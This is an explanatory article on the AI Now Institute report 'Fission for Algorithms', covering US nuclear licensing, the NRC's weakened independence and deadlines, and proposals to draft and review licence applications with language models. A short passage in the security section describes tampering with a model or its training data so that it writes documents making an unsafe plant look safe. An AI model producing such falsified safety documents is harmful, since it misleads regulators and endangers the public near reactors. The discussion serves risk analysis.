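# The AI Now Institute's report Fission for Algorithms and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

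## The report, its authors and the licensing system it defends

*Fission for Algorithms*, by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, is a report on artificial intelligence and nuclear safety. The AI Now Institute, a US think tank that studies the AI industry and its influence on public policy, published it in November 2025. It covers how data centers' demand for electricity puts pressure on nuclear regulation, above all in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors and nuclear materials. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that governments and companies are weakening long-standing safety practice to meet the AI industry's timetable. They also argue that large language models, AI systems trained on text to write in response to instructions, are unfit to write the documents a reactor license depends on.

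Guerra specializes in the assurance of complex digital systems, which means showing that they are safe enough to rely on. She has worked for decades with the NRC, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the AI Now Institute took her on as an adviser when it began working on energy infrastructure. Khlaaf is AI Now's head AI scientist. She and Sarah Myers West had already written about weakened risk thresholds for AI in national security, and the report extends that argument to reactors.

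404 Media's *Power Companies Are Using AI To Build Nuclear Power Plants*, a November 2025 interview with both authors, describes them as proponents of nuclear power. "It's safe because we make it safe," Guerra told the outlet. They fear accidents, and they also fear that a careless expansion would destroy public trust in a technology they want for cutting carbon emissions.

### The gap between demand and construction

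Guerra and Khlaaf write that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large conventional reactor produces about 1 gigawatt, and developing a nuclear plant often takes 10 to 20 years. The industry would therefore need five to fifty new large reactors within about three years of the report's publication, but a plant begun that month would open between 2035 and 2045.

The 5-to-50-gigawatt range is loose. *Fission for Algorithms* takes it from Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations to the White House and from a *Fortune* article on OpenAI's reported wish for data centers of 5 gigawatts each, so the lower end looks like the draw of a single site. The mismatch also applies only to new construction. Owners can restart a closed reactor or raise the output of a running one sooner than they can build a new reactor, and the report mentions a federal target of 5 gigawatts from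 such increases. But new large plants could not supply even the lower end of the range by 2028, because a reactor begun in 2025 would be finished years after that.

Guerra and Khlaaf object to three developments in nuclear power. Governments are loosening safety rules, including the principles behind radiation limits, and reducing the regulator's independence. Companies and national laboratories are turning to language models to draft licence documents. Technology firms are backing untried reactor designs, such as small modular reactors, on schedules that the authors call infeasible.

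*Fission for Algorithms* also argues that societies have accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because reactors supply homes with low-carbon electricity, and that a reactor serving only a data center exposes its neighbors to radiation risk without that benefit. Anyone who expects large public benefits from AI will dispute this and weigh those benefits against the risk. The report's engineering objections do not depend on this argument.

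### How a reactor gets its licence

Licensing requires an applicant to show the regulator, stage by stage, that it understands and controls a plant's risks. Details differ between countries, but Guerra and Khlaaf describe a common sequence: review of the site and design, construction, commissioning and operation, continuing oversight, and decommissioning, when the operator retires the plant. The regulator typically must authorize the end of each step, which lets it stop a project before a mistake becomes more expensive to undo.

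Every US plant running in 2020 had been licensed through a two-step process, which the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes. The company first applies for a construction permit, with a safety analysis report and an assessment of the plant's environmental impact. NRC staff check whether the application contains enough information to review. If it does, they hold a public meeting near the site and begin a detailed review. They examine the local geology, weather and population, the plant's design and expected response to hypothetical accidents, its radioactive discharges, the emergency plans and the applicant's technical qualifications.

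The staff publish their findings in a safety evaluation report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of technical experts, does its own review and reports to the agency's five commissioners. A board of one lawyer and two technically qualified members then holds a mandatory public hearing, which people outside the company can petition to join as full parties.

Once the company has the permit, it may build the plant. During construction it applies for an operating licence, and the staff and the committee review the plant again, this time based on its final design. A hearing takes place at this stage only if someone with an affected interest asks for one. By the early 2000s the NRC and its predecessor had issued 126 operating licences, while about 100 other plants had entered the process without completing it, "for various reasons", according to *Nuclear Power Plant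 Licensing Process*, an older NRC brochure.

Since 1989 applicants have been able to seek a combined licence instead, which authorizes construction and then operation, provided that the company completes a list of inspections and tests agreed in advance. A developer can also obtain approval for a site before choosing a reactor, or have the NRC certify a standard design for 15 years. Later applications can rely on either approval without reopening the questions it settled. An error in a certified design can therefore be hard to correct, because the NRC can change the design only if it finds a breach of the rules that applied at certification or a need to protect public health and safety.

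The licensing system has changed since Guerra and Khlaaf described it. In March 2026 the NRC added a third route, Part 53, for reactors of any technology, which took effect on April 29. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a law firm's briefing, explains that Part 53 gives developers more freedom in design but requires them to produce more risk analysis of their own. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July. In November the agency announced a rule that focuses its advisory committee on novel and safety-significant issues, in a release that Newsroom America carried as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

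Guerra and Khlaaf defend the paperwork mainly for the thinking it requires. In their view, the people who run a hazardous plant should understand its risks, compare possible designs and be able to explain to a regulator why the result is safe. Guerra conceded to 404 Media that licensing is slow and that not all of it is useful, but said that "the process of doing that, in a way, is really the objective". Critics could use this concession to argue that a company would lose nothing by automating the useless parts, and the dispute would then be about which parts those are.

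### How engineers show that a plant is safe

The safety analysis report is the main document of a US licence application. It describes the plant and its site, analyses hypothetical accidents and explains which safety features would prevent them or limit their effects. A preliminary version supports the application for a construction permit. The final version adds the finished design, the operating limits and the emergency procedures. Federal regulations prescribe the report's contents.

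British regulators set goals and principles and leave the licensee to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The main claim in a simple safety case might be that a reactor will stay cool after losing its connection to the grid. Narrower claims support it, for example that the diesel generators will start and that the batteries will last until they do, and each is backed by test records. A reviewer looks for claims that have too little evidence or are missing altogether. The UK principle that Guerra and Khlaaf cite requires operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards", so a well-formatted document is not enough by itself.

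Much of the content comes from two older ideas, defense in depth and the design-basis accident. Defense in depth means placing several barriers between radioactive material and the public, so that one failure does not cause a release. In a typical reactor, the barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the steel vessel and its piping, and the containment building, with redundant safety systems to protect them. A design-basis accident is one that a plant must withstand without harm to people or the environment. A 1973 study by the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, introduced both ideas.

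Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how likely accident sequences are and what harm they would do. The engineer Chauncey Starr laid the groundwork in 1969, and the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 applied the method to nuclear plants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its main cooling pumps once in ten years, the backup pumps then fail to start once in a thousand tries, and operators fail to restore cooling in one such case out of ten. Multiplying 0.1 per year by 0.001 and 0.1 gives 0.00001 per year, or core damage by this route about once in 100,000 years. Analysts do this for every sequence they can identify and add up the results.

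A full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor covers three levels: damage to the core, release of radiation from the containment, and illness or death among the people exposed. The third level requires an estimate of how dose affects the risk of disease. That estimate relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose.

The method's results are only as reliable as its inputs. In the example, the multiplication would be worthless if a flood disabled the main and backup pumps together. The 1975 study relied on uncertain data about equipment and left out several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and aging components. The NRC moved away from it early in 1979.

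On March 28, 1979, part of the reactor core melted at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began with fairly minor equipment failures, including a failed valve. The control room gave the operators too little information, their training had not prepared them for what they saw, and they deliberately suspended the plant's most essential safety system. Guerra and Khlaaf recount that the discarded study had rated this type of accident among the most probable, and that the event restored the reputation of probabilistic methods. It also showed that calculations based on hardware alone miss the effects of operators' information, training and decisions.

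That lesson led to an emphasis on safety culture, an organization's habit of putting safety first, in which people take responsibility for the problems they find and learn from accidents elsewhere. Regulators and industry bodies wrote guidance on it, and it became a condition of a plant's readiness to operate. Guerra and Khlaaf count it as part of safety for the same reason, and much of their case against AI drafting depends on it. They argue that engineers who delegate the reasoning to AI may lack the understanding they need when the plant behaves unexpectedly.

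### Recommendations and reception

*Fission for Algorithms* ends with a warning but no list of recommendations. The AI Now Institute makes its recommendations in its data center policy toolkit, where it urges the federal government to reject AI as a reason to roll back nuclear safety rules, reject nuclear expansion for the benefit of AI firms, ban generative AI from nuclear permitting, restore the NRC's independence and reinstate global standards for radiation protection.

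The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, the toolkit page adapted from the report, is blunter than the report and in one place changes its meaning. Guerra and Khlaaf write in the report that the loss of independence lets the government enforce positions that "may otherwise have been independently deemed perilous", which is a conjecture about what an independent regulator would have decided. In the toolkit page, those positions "have been independently deemed perilous", which presents the conjecture as a finding.

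The fullest public discussion of the report is still the 404 Media interview, in which Khlaaf said of Microsoft's proposal to draft licence papers with AI, "Nuclear licensing is a process, it's not a set of documents." As an example of a dangerous error, she said that if a model gets one letter or digit of a software version wrong, engineers may expect the wrong behavior from the equipment, and the mistake can spread. She compared this with the minor failures that cascaded at Three Mile Island. That accident shows that small faults can grow inside a plant, but not how often a drafting error would get past reviewers and into the hardware.

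Matthew Wald, an independent nuclear energy analyst and former *New York Times* journalist, drew a nearly opposite lesson from the same accident. He told 404 Media that an almost identical event had begun earlier at a reactor in Ohio, and that nobody had told the operators in Pennsylvania. He argued that AI that organized records from many plants could have helped, and that in licensing it could help applicants and regulators see precedent more clearly. Wald added that anyone who uses AI unquestioningly "is asking for trouble". He and Khlaaf disagree less than it seems, because Wald mostly defends AI that finds and arranges existing records, while Khlaaf objects to AI that writes new safety arguments.

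Other coverage was brief and largely sympathetic. Red Hot Cyber's *Nuclear power entirely in the hands of AI!* (2025) repeated the warning that algorithms cannot replace a multi-step safety process. The blog Pivot to AI, in a post that Pam (2025) recirculated, stressed that the authors favor nuclear power and want companies to do it properly. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) had already raised some of the same concerns that April, before the report appeared, warning that AI could introduce unexpected modes of failure and erode the skills of operators, regulators and researchers.

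A few weeks after the report was published, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy (DOE), which promotes nuclear energy and runs the national laboratories, presented plans for AI in reactor design, licensing and operation at an IAEA symposium in Vienna on December 3, 2025. According to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Bahran forecast less than five percent "human intervention during normal operations" on one slide, but also spoke of keeping humans in the loop for design work. Khlaaf took the talk as proof that AI-written licensing was now DOE strategy and not just a few isolated private projects. Guerra, who was in the audience, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade and that people would lose the know-how to respond.

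Microsoft, Westinghouse, the NRC and the American Nuclear Society, the field's professional association, are not known to have replied formally to the report, and no AI researcher is known to have published a rebuttal. When 404 Media asked the two companies for comment, Microsoft declined and Westinghouse, which markets its own AI for licensing work, did not respond. The NRC kept adopting AI, and in June 2026 its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that it was shortening the agency's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

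## Using language models to write and review licence applications

By late 2025 several firms were offering language models for licensing work. Microsoft had presented a proposal in slides dated September 2024, and Idaho National Laboratory, a DOE research site, announced in July 2025 that it would use Microsoft's software. Westinghouse had trained a model called bertha on its own nuclear data. According to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025), Atomic Canyon, a California startup, was training a model on more than 50 million pages of NRC documents with computing power from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios that the NRC and the industry would need a lot of help to meet the government's new 18-month deadline for reactor decisions.

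These companies market their products as a way to save time. In *AI For Permitting*, a Microsoft presentation to an NRC workshop, Lacich estimated a saving of 25 to 75 percent of the cost of compiling permitting documents, but gave no calculation.

### Why Guerra and Khlaaf oppose AI drafting

Guerra and Khlaaf believe the paperwork matters because of the thinking that goes into it. If a model writes it, the applicant may end up with a complete document without fully understanding the plant.

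A model can also make mistakes that are hard to see. Because it writes fluent text in the right format, a misread regulation or a wrong dose limit looks much like the correct sentences around it. Companies answer that qualified people will review every draft. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that even experts will miss some of the errors because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Reviewers could counter the bias by checking every statement meticulously, but Guerra and Khlaaf expect this to take longer than writing the document without AI.

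Whether the objection about understanding applies depends on how a company uses the model. Engineers still understand a cooling system if they analyze it themselves and then use a model to put the results into the NRC's format, but they may not if they ask the model which accidents to analyze.

Guerra and Khlaaf found prompts in Microsoft's 2024 slides that suggest the user understands very little. In one, the user shows the model a diagram of an intake well from a plant's renewal application and asks what it is. In another, the user supplies a table of permits and asks the model to "create a similar table but for the project in Pennsylvania". Guerra and Khlaaf object that nuclear staff must be suitably qualified and experienced, and that nobody who needed this kind of help could work on a licence.

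Sales demonstrations tend to be simple, so the prompts are weak evidence of how a utility's engineers would use the software. The Pennsylvania request is still worrying, because the permits a project needs depend on where it is, and a model that copies the layout of the old table could fill it with permits that merely sound right. Microsoft also wrote that its system could extend to other regulatory regimes "so long as training data exists for it". Guerra and Khlaaf are right to reject the idea that available data guarantees accurate results, because past applications show how other companies satisfied a regulator but don't establish whether a new plant is safe.

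### The studies of accuracy and speed

To assess accuracy, Guerra and Khlaaf rely on a test that OpenAI published in 2024. Jason Wei and colleagues collected several thousand short factual questions, each with a single verifiable answer, and chose ones that OpenAI's models tended to get wrong. Without documents or a search engine, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored under 50 percent. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90 percent of the same questions correctly. Licensing tools also look up information, so the 2024 scores are poor evidence of how accurate they are. But finding a fact is easier than judging whether the evidence supports a safety claim.

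Guerra and Khlaaf call the scores "a far cry" from the 95 to 99 percent reliability that, they write, nuclear systems are expected to reach. The two percentages measure different things. The reliability of a backup generator, for example, is how often it starts when the plant needs it, while a quiz score is the share of deliberately difficult questions that a model answers correctly. The figure that matters here is the share of statements in a licence document that are true, which neither percentage measures, and 99 percent might be too low for that. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite no source for the range and do not compare it with the error rate of documents written by people.

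The best source *Fission for Algorithms* cites on safety arguments is a NASA literature review, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, March 2025). Graydon and Lehman had noticed "some buzz" about AI in certification, including a Federal Aviation Administration roadmap that suggested generating certification documents automatically, and they looked for scientific evidence to support it. They found no study that compared the costs of different ways of producing or assessing such arguments, and none that measured how automation affected the people supervising it. They also doubted that further training on safety documents would help, because imitating existing arguments gives a model no new information about how those arguments might fail.

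The review found the case for automation unproven, but it did not show by experiment that language models fail at the work. Guerra and Khlaaf therefore go further than the review when they treat the technology as incapable of it. Graydon and Lehman's warning about supervision is harder to dismiss. They concluded that automation changes the human's role in a way that "might set the human up to fail".

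As evidence of automation bias, Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2011 systematic review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, which dealt largely with computerized advice to doctors. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. The effect may differ in size for nuclear engineers with weeks to check a document, but there is little reason to think that they are immune.

*Fission for Algorithms* cites a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, when discussing the time needed to check AI output. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them faster. In February 2026, METR reported that AI was probably now speeding programmers up, but that it could no longer measure the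 effect well, partly because many programmers did not want to do tasks without AI.

Earlier experiments had found gains on other kinds of work. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) cites one that measured a 55.8 percent speedup on a structured programming task. The 19 percent slowdown therefore isn't a general rule about experts using AI. But programming results may overstate how much AI would help with licence documents, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, and nobody can test a licence document that way.

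### The Department of Energy's test

The Department of Energy (2026) announced on March 26 that Gordian, an AI tool made by the startup Everstar, had converted one of the department's safety analyses into part of an NRC licence application. Gordian ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Idaho and Argonne National Laboratories took part in the project.

The team began with documents that experts had already written. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) lists them as the safety analysis for the Idaho site, a preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, and an analysis for a facility that tests very small reactors. Gordian also had access to the NRC's document database and federal regulations.

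It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents for relevant passages and a language model writes from them and cites them. Experts had also written "skill modules", sets of instructions for each stage of the work. These required the model to state only what it could cite, matched the source material to NRC requirements, specified what each section should contain and included checks on the output.

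Gordian produced 208 pages, equivalent to chapter 5 of an application, in about a day. DOE said a team would typically need four to six weeks. Gordian also flagged missing and inconsistent information in the source documents. An expert reviewed the result for accuracy, omissions, consistency, grammar and structure, and described it as "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft.

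A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the tool had trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges. In an invented example, a coolant normally runs at 700 to 750 degrees and must never exceed 850. A document that gave 850 as the top of the operating range would let operators treat that temperature as normal. Guerra and Khlaaf had predicted this kind of mistake, in which a genuine number from the source is misused in a sentence that reads well. DOE left the problem out of its announcement, where it promised output that was "computed and verified, not inferred".

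DOE published no error rate and was still developing a rubric for grading the tool's performance. The one-day figure covers only generating the text, not the time experts spent writing the skill modules and reviewing and correcting the chapter. The four to six weeks is a typical figure, not the result of a team writing the same chapter for comparison. The reactor was generic, and the chapter was not part of a real application. Most importantly, experts had already done the safety analysis. The test is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up the tedious work of restating an analysis for a different regulator, but it did not test whether AI can do the analysis itself.

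### An illustration of errors left after review

A short calculation shows why the missing figures matter. All the numbers in it are illustrative except the page count.

Suppose that each of the 208 pages contains ten checkable statements and that the model gets 99 percent of the 2,080 right. The draft then has about 21 errors. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of them leaves 2, but if automation bias lowers the catch rate to 70 percent, 6 remain. If human authors get 2 percent of the statements wrong and a reviewer without automation bias catches 90 percent of their errors, about 4 remain. The AI draft could therefore end up better or worse than the human one, depending on how much the bias affects the reviewer. The comparison also depends on the severity of the errors, because one wrong safety limit matters more than several wrong page references.

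The time savings are just as sensitive to how long checking takes. If four people would have spent five weeks on the chapter, at 40 hours a week, the company saves 800 hours of drafting. Fifteen minutes of extra checking per statement would use up 520 of those hours. About 23 minutes would cancel the saving, and at half an hour the company would have been quicker without AI. Guerra and Khlaaf may be right about how much work careful checking takes, but neither they nor DOE have measurements from licensing work.

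In its part of the workshop presentation with Microsoft, Idaho National Laboratory proposed having its experts question AI-generated documents as a regulator would, and counting the errors. The laboratory's pilot projects included a licence renewal for Idaho State University's small research reactor.

### AI in the regulator's own reviews

The NRC's staff may catch errors in an application drafted with AI, but fewer people remain to notice errors in the staff's own AI-assisted review. If applicants and staff rely on similar models, they may also miss the same errors.

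So far the NRC has described fairly modest uses. Kock and Bowman (2025), in *NRC Licensing Efficiency Initiatives Update*, a memo by two of the agency's office directors, wrote that staff were testing an internal generative AI tool on an application for a new uranium enrichment plant and using Microsoft's Copilot Chat to find precedents and compare documents. Flanders and Sall (2025), in *NRC's AI Journey*, named the agency's first internal tool, SimplifAI. They also announced plans for 2026 to use AI in acceptance reviews, the initial check that an application is complete enough to examine, and to try AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

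Graham reported, under a headline that referred to months, that Basia Sall said in June 2026 that AI was shortening reviews. Reviews have become shorter. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, a web page from December 2025, compares planned and actual schedules. The review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming took 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the review of Kairos Power's Hermes 2 test reactor took 10 instead of 14. But those figures do not isolate the effect of AI, and the NRC approved Hermes 2 in 2024, before it had delivered its first internal AI tool.

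The agency has other explanations for the gains. Staff reused environmental information from an earlier Kairos review, and they now draft safety evaluations sooner. A trial in which staff read draft chapters before the formal application cut the estimated schedule and cost of fuel-facility reviews by more than half. Dave and colleagues, who favor automation, say that the NRC, without using AI, cut staff hours by 35 percent and schedules by 40 percent on operating-reactor licensing. The NRC would have to compare similar reviews done with and without AI to know what AI adds.

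Applicants and the NRC remain responsible for their work when they use language models. NRC rules require applicants to submit information that is complete and accurate in all material respects, however they produced it, and the agency must make the safety finding itself. Since April 2025, federal policy has also required human oversight, an impact assessment and continuous monitoring when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects safety.

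Dave and colleagues, at Argonne and Idaho National Laboratories, go much further and propose that AI agents working for the applicant and the NRC exchange questions and answers directly, with humans approving formal requests and final safety decisions. They project that this would cut the cost of a design review by 50 to 77 percent and its length from 42 months to 15.

The baseline assumes 4,000 formal questions, each taking an average of 89 hours at $250 an hour, for a total of $89 million. Even the conservative case assumes that AI could replace 70 percent of the labor on routine questions and 40 percent on novel ones, so large savings follow almost directly from the assumptions. The calculation does not account for mistakes that reviewers miss.

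The system, in which agents represent the applicant and the regulator, was tried on one mock review of software that detects faults in a sodium test loop. The agents resolved a question about the software's settings and a follow-up in under two minutes. On another topic, the applicant's agent stated that the test reports had not had an independent quality review, and the regulator's agent drafted a formal request, subject to human approval. That was a sensible result, but the exercise did not measure how often the agents would make mistakes on such questions.

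The paper also reads too much into its finding that 95 percent of 1,236 documents from NRC files had no "blocking issues", which it takes as a sign that many questions are simple clarifications. A blocked document is one that is waiting for something like NRC guidance or data from a supplier, so an unblocked question can still be very hard. In the paper's own cost model, only 12 percent of questions are routine, while 57 percent are complex and need 120 hours each.

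Dave (2026), in the May presentation *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, compared the projected cost of $28 million with $500 million and seven years for an earlier design by the company NuScale, an apparent saving of 94 percent. The paper's $89 million is the fairer comparison, because the projection covers only asking and answering the regulator's questions, whereas the $500 million was NuScale's spending on its whole application.

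### AI inside the plant

The US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in 2024. They asked for continuous monitoring, reliable data, clear documentation and a modular design that makes faults easier to isolate. They also acknowledged, as MeriTalk's Weslan Hansen reported, that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. This is a serious obstacle for AI that helps to run a reactor, because a probabilistic risk assessment depends on that figure. It matters less for AI that drafts text, because reviewers can count the errors in a sample.

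Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum* as reporting that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations, and that most had accepted. In August, Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant that answers staff's questions. The DOE slide forecast much more automation, with less than five percent human intervention in normal operation. In a comment that the AI Now Institute republished, Khlaaf called the DOE's plans "even more ambitious (and dangerous)" than earlier proposals and said that they included "the elimination of human intervention". The slide still left a small role for humans, and it concerned running a plant, not licensing one. But it suggests how far some officials hope to reduce the human role that they invoke when they defend AI drafting.

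### Sensitive data and tampered models

Guerra and Khlaaf's security argument would apply even to a model that made no errors. Microsoft says in its slides that its system needs "real-time and project specific data" as well as old applications. A company that supplies such data gives an AI provider information about its plant, and some nuclear information is subject to export controls because it could help a weapons program. A model trained on the data may also later reveal parts of it to people with no right to see it.

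An attacker might tamper with the model or its training data so that it produces documents that make an unsafe plant look safe. Nuclear engineers normally guard against corrupted components by recording where every part came from and who changed it. This is hard to do with commercial language models, because buyers usually can't find out where the training data came from or who prepared it.

How much this matters depends on the document. Many licence applications are largely public, and *Fission for Algorithms* overstates the danger when it calls the knowledge needed for power plants and for weapons "analogous". Enrichment is more sensitive, since the same technology can make reactor fuel or weapons material, and the NRC chose an enrichment application for its pilot. Running a model on the agency's own secure systems would reduce the risk of leaks, but would not reveal where the model's training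 data came from. The DOE test avoided the problem by using open documents. Its next phase will use safety analyses from willing participants and will need a secure environment.

### A ban or supervised use

The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* supports its proposed ban with a short argument that models often make errors and that even minute errors can have catastrophic consequences.

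That reasoning would also rule out human drafters, because people make errors too. Licensing has several layers of review to catch those errors, and the page offers no evidence that AI drafts contain more errors after review than human ones. A ban this broad would stop NRC staff from using a chatbot to find a precedent, even though they can open the cited document and check whether it fits. It would also rule out Gordian's most useful work, finding gaps and inconsistencies in documents written by experts.

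The usual alternative is supervised use. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, grants that language models can do useful analysis for federal agencies, but insists on rigorous staff review and procedures to ensure that it happens. The second condition is difficult to meet in nuclear licensing because a reviewer with a deadline and 208 pages of fluent text has a strong incentive to skim.

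A narrower rule would fit the evidence better than a ban. Companies and the NRC could use AI to search, compare and reformat documents, with a person checking each citation. Qualified engineers would still have to choose the accidents to analyze, set the limits and write the argument that the plant is safe. Before anyone relaxed this rule, the NRC could plant known errors in AI-written chapters and count how many its reviewers found. If they missed a swapped safety limit, AI Now's case for a ban would be much stronger.

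## The regulator's independence, its deadlines and new reactor designs

Any limit on AI drafting would need a regulator willing to enforce it. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the NRC is losing its freedom to resist political pressure, and that this pressure is strongest when the agency judges new reactor designs, where it has the least experience.

### The president's power over the commission

Congress created the NRC in 1974 because the Atomic Energy Commission had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and it gave the new agency only the regulatory role. The NRC's five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

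Guerra and Khlaaf overstate the NRC's independence when they describe it as having been "shielded from political or industry influence" ever since. Presidents have always nominated the commissioners and chosen the chairman, and Congress controls the budget. But a president could not lawfully dismiss commissioners over a safety decision.

On February 18, 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, that put the rules of independent agencies under review by the White House Office of Management and Budget. The review covers rules but not decisions on individual licences, so on its own it gave the president no say over a particular reactor. In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner and former chairman, who said that the president had given no cause.

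A year later, the Supreme Court removed most of the doubt about whether such dismissals were legal. It ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal at will. The majority reasoned that officers who exercise executive power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. The Court overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that independent agencies had relied on, but left open whether the Federal Reserve might be different.

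The case did not directly concern the NRC. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School said in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) that the ruling also does not explicitly end the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's protections. But *The End of the Independent Agency*, by the law firm Sidley, lists the NRC among the agencies that Congress modeled on the trade commission. The NRC also writes and enforces binding rules, which the Court treated as executive work. A dismissed NRC commissioner who sued would therefore probably lose.

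Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC in her dissent and argued that Congress had meant fields such as nuclear energy to "operate at a distance from partisan politics". The majority answered that voters can punish a president for bad decisions, but this argument is weaker for reactors than for most other fields. A plant licensed in 2026 may run into the 2080s, and a design weakness may not show until long after the president who hurried the review has left office.

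The power to fire commissioners can matter even if a president never uses it. Jody Freeman, also at Harvard, told Clark and colleagues that energy commissioners would now be more likely to yield to the White House. She recalled that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had resisted Trump's efforts to favor coal in his first term, and doubted that it would do so again.

### Executive Order 14300

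Trump's order of May 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), aimed to change the NRC's staffing, rules and culture. He complained that the agency charges applicants by the hour and so earns more from a slow review. He also pointed out that 133 of the reactors the United States authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two of those authorized since had entered commercial operation.

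The complaint about fees is partly justified. NuScale's application took seven years and cost $500 million, which helps explain why developers wanted a faster process. But the reactor count is poor evidence that the NRC was the main obstacle. According to the order, the agency authorized more than two reactors after 1978, so companies abandoned some projects that it had already approved.

The best-known provision gives the NRC at most 18 months to reach a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type. The limit is one year for an application to continue operating an existing reactor. The NRC may pause these deadlines only for a failure by the applicant, and it must enforce them by capping the fees it can recover.

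Guerra and Khlaaf call the NRC's deadlines arbitrary because they apply whether or not a design has a safety record. Suppose that in month 17 the staff find a possible flaw in an unfamiliar cooling system and need three more months to analyze it. If the applicant has supplied everything the staff asked for, the NRC would miss its deadline and might have to pay for the extra work itself.

The NRC can still meet the deadline by refusing an application, so the time limit doesn't by itself lower the safety standard. The danger is that commissioners who reject a favored project for lack of time would have to defend that choice to a president who can dismiss them.

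Trump also ordered layoffs at the NRC but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. He told the agency to assign at least 20 officials to rewrite its regulations, with help from the White House and the Department of Government Efficiency, his cost-cutting program. They were to revise the radiation limits, set stricter conditions for when the NRC could demand design changes during construction, and reduce inspection and security requirements. Proposed rules were due within nine months and final rules within 18, by November 23, 2026.

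By March 2026, the NRC had missed the nine-month deadline for most of its major proposals, which its public schedule, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, still listed as planned for later that spring and summer. POWER Magazine's coverage page, *Executive Order 14300*, reports that the agency also began a major reorganization in February, while its workload was growing.

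### Test reactors without an NRC licence

DOE has long authorized reactors at its own laboratories. Through its Reactor Pilot Program, announced in 2025, it began using the same process to authorize companies' test reactors at other sites. DOE told applicants that these reactors "will not require Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing" and that the NRC would handle approved designs quickly if the companies later wanted licences.

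Guerra and Khlaaf treat the program as a sign that the NRC is deferring to DOE. An agreement that the NRC itself made with DOE on October 24, 2025 is better evidence. Under it, NRC reviews of a DOE-approved reactor will focus on new risks or safety issues, such as design changes. This partly restores the arrangement Congress ended in 1974, because DOE, which promotes nuclear energy, would now also settle some safety questions.

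Reusing DOE's work can still be sensible. If DOE has measured how fast a reactor's control rods drop, the NRC gains little by having the company measure it again. But DOE might have accepted a thin containment because the test site was remote. If the company then wants to build the same reactor beside a town, the NRC has to recognize that DOE's judgment depended on the site and no longer holds.

The NRC's final rule of October 22, 2026 deals with this problem better than Trump's order, which had told the agency to look solely at risks arising from the new use. Under the published rule, a company may cite a DOE or military authorization as evidence that its design can perform its safety functions, provided the design has been tested and shown to be capable of working safely. The company must explain how that evidence meets each NRC requirement it is meant to satisfy, and address any change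 in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. If it applies under Part 53, the new route for reactors of any technology, it must also consider how the plant's systems affect one another and the full range of conditions in which they have to work.

Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency received 136 comments on its draft and responded by clarifying that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement. The rule gives companies another way to prove that a reactor is safe, but they must still prove it. How much it weakens review will depend on how hard NRC staff question DOE's findings and how much testing they accept as enough. A few months of operation can show that a reactor starts and shuts down properly, but cannot show how its metal will age over 40 years.

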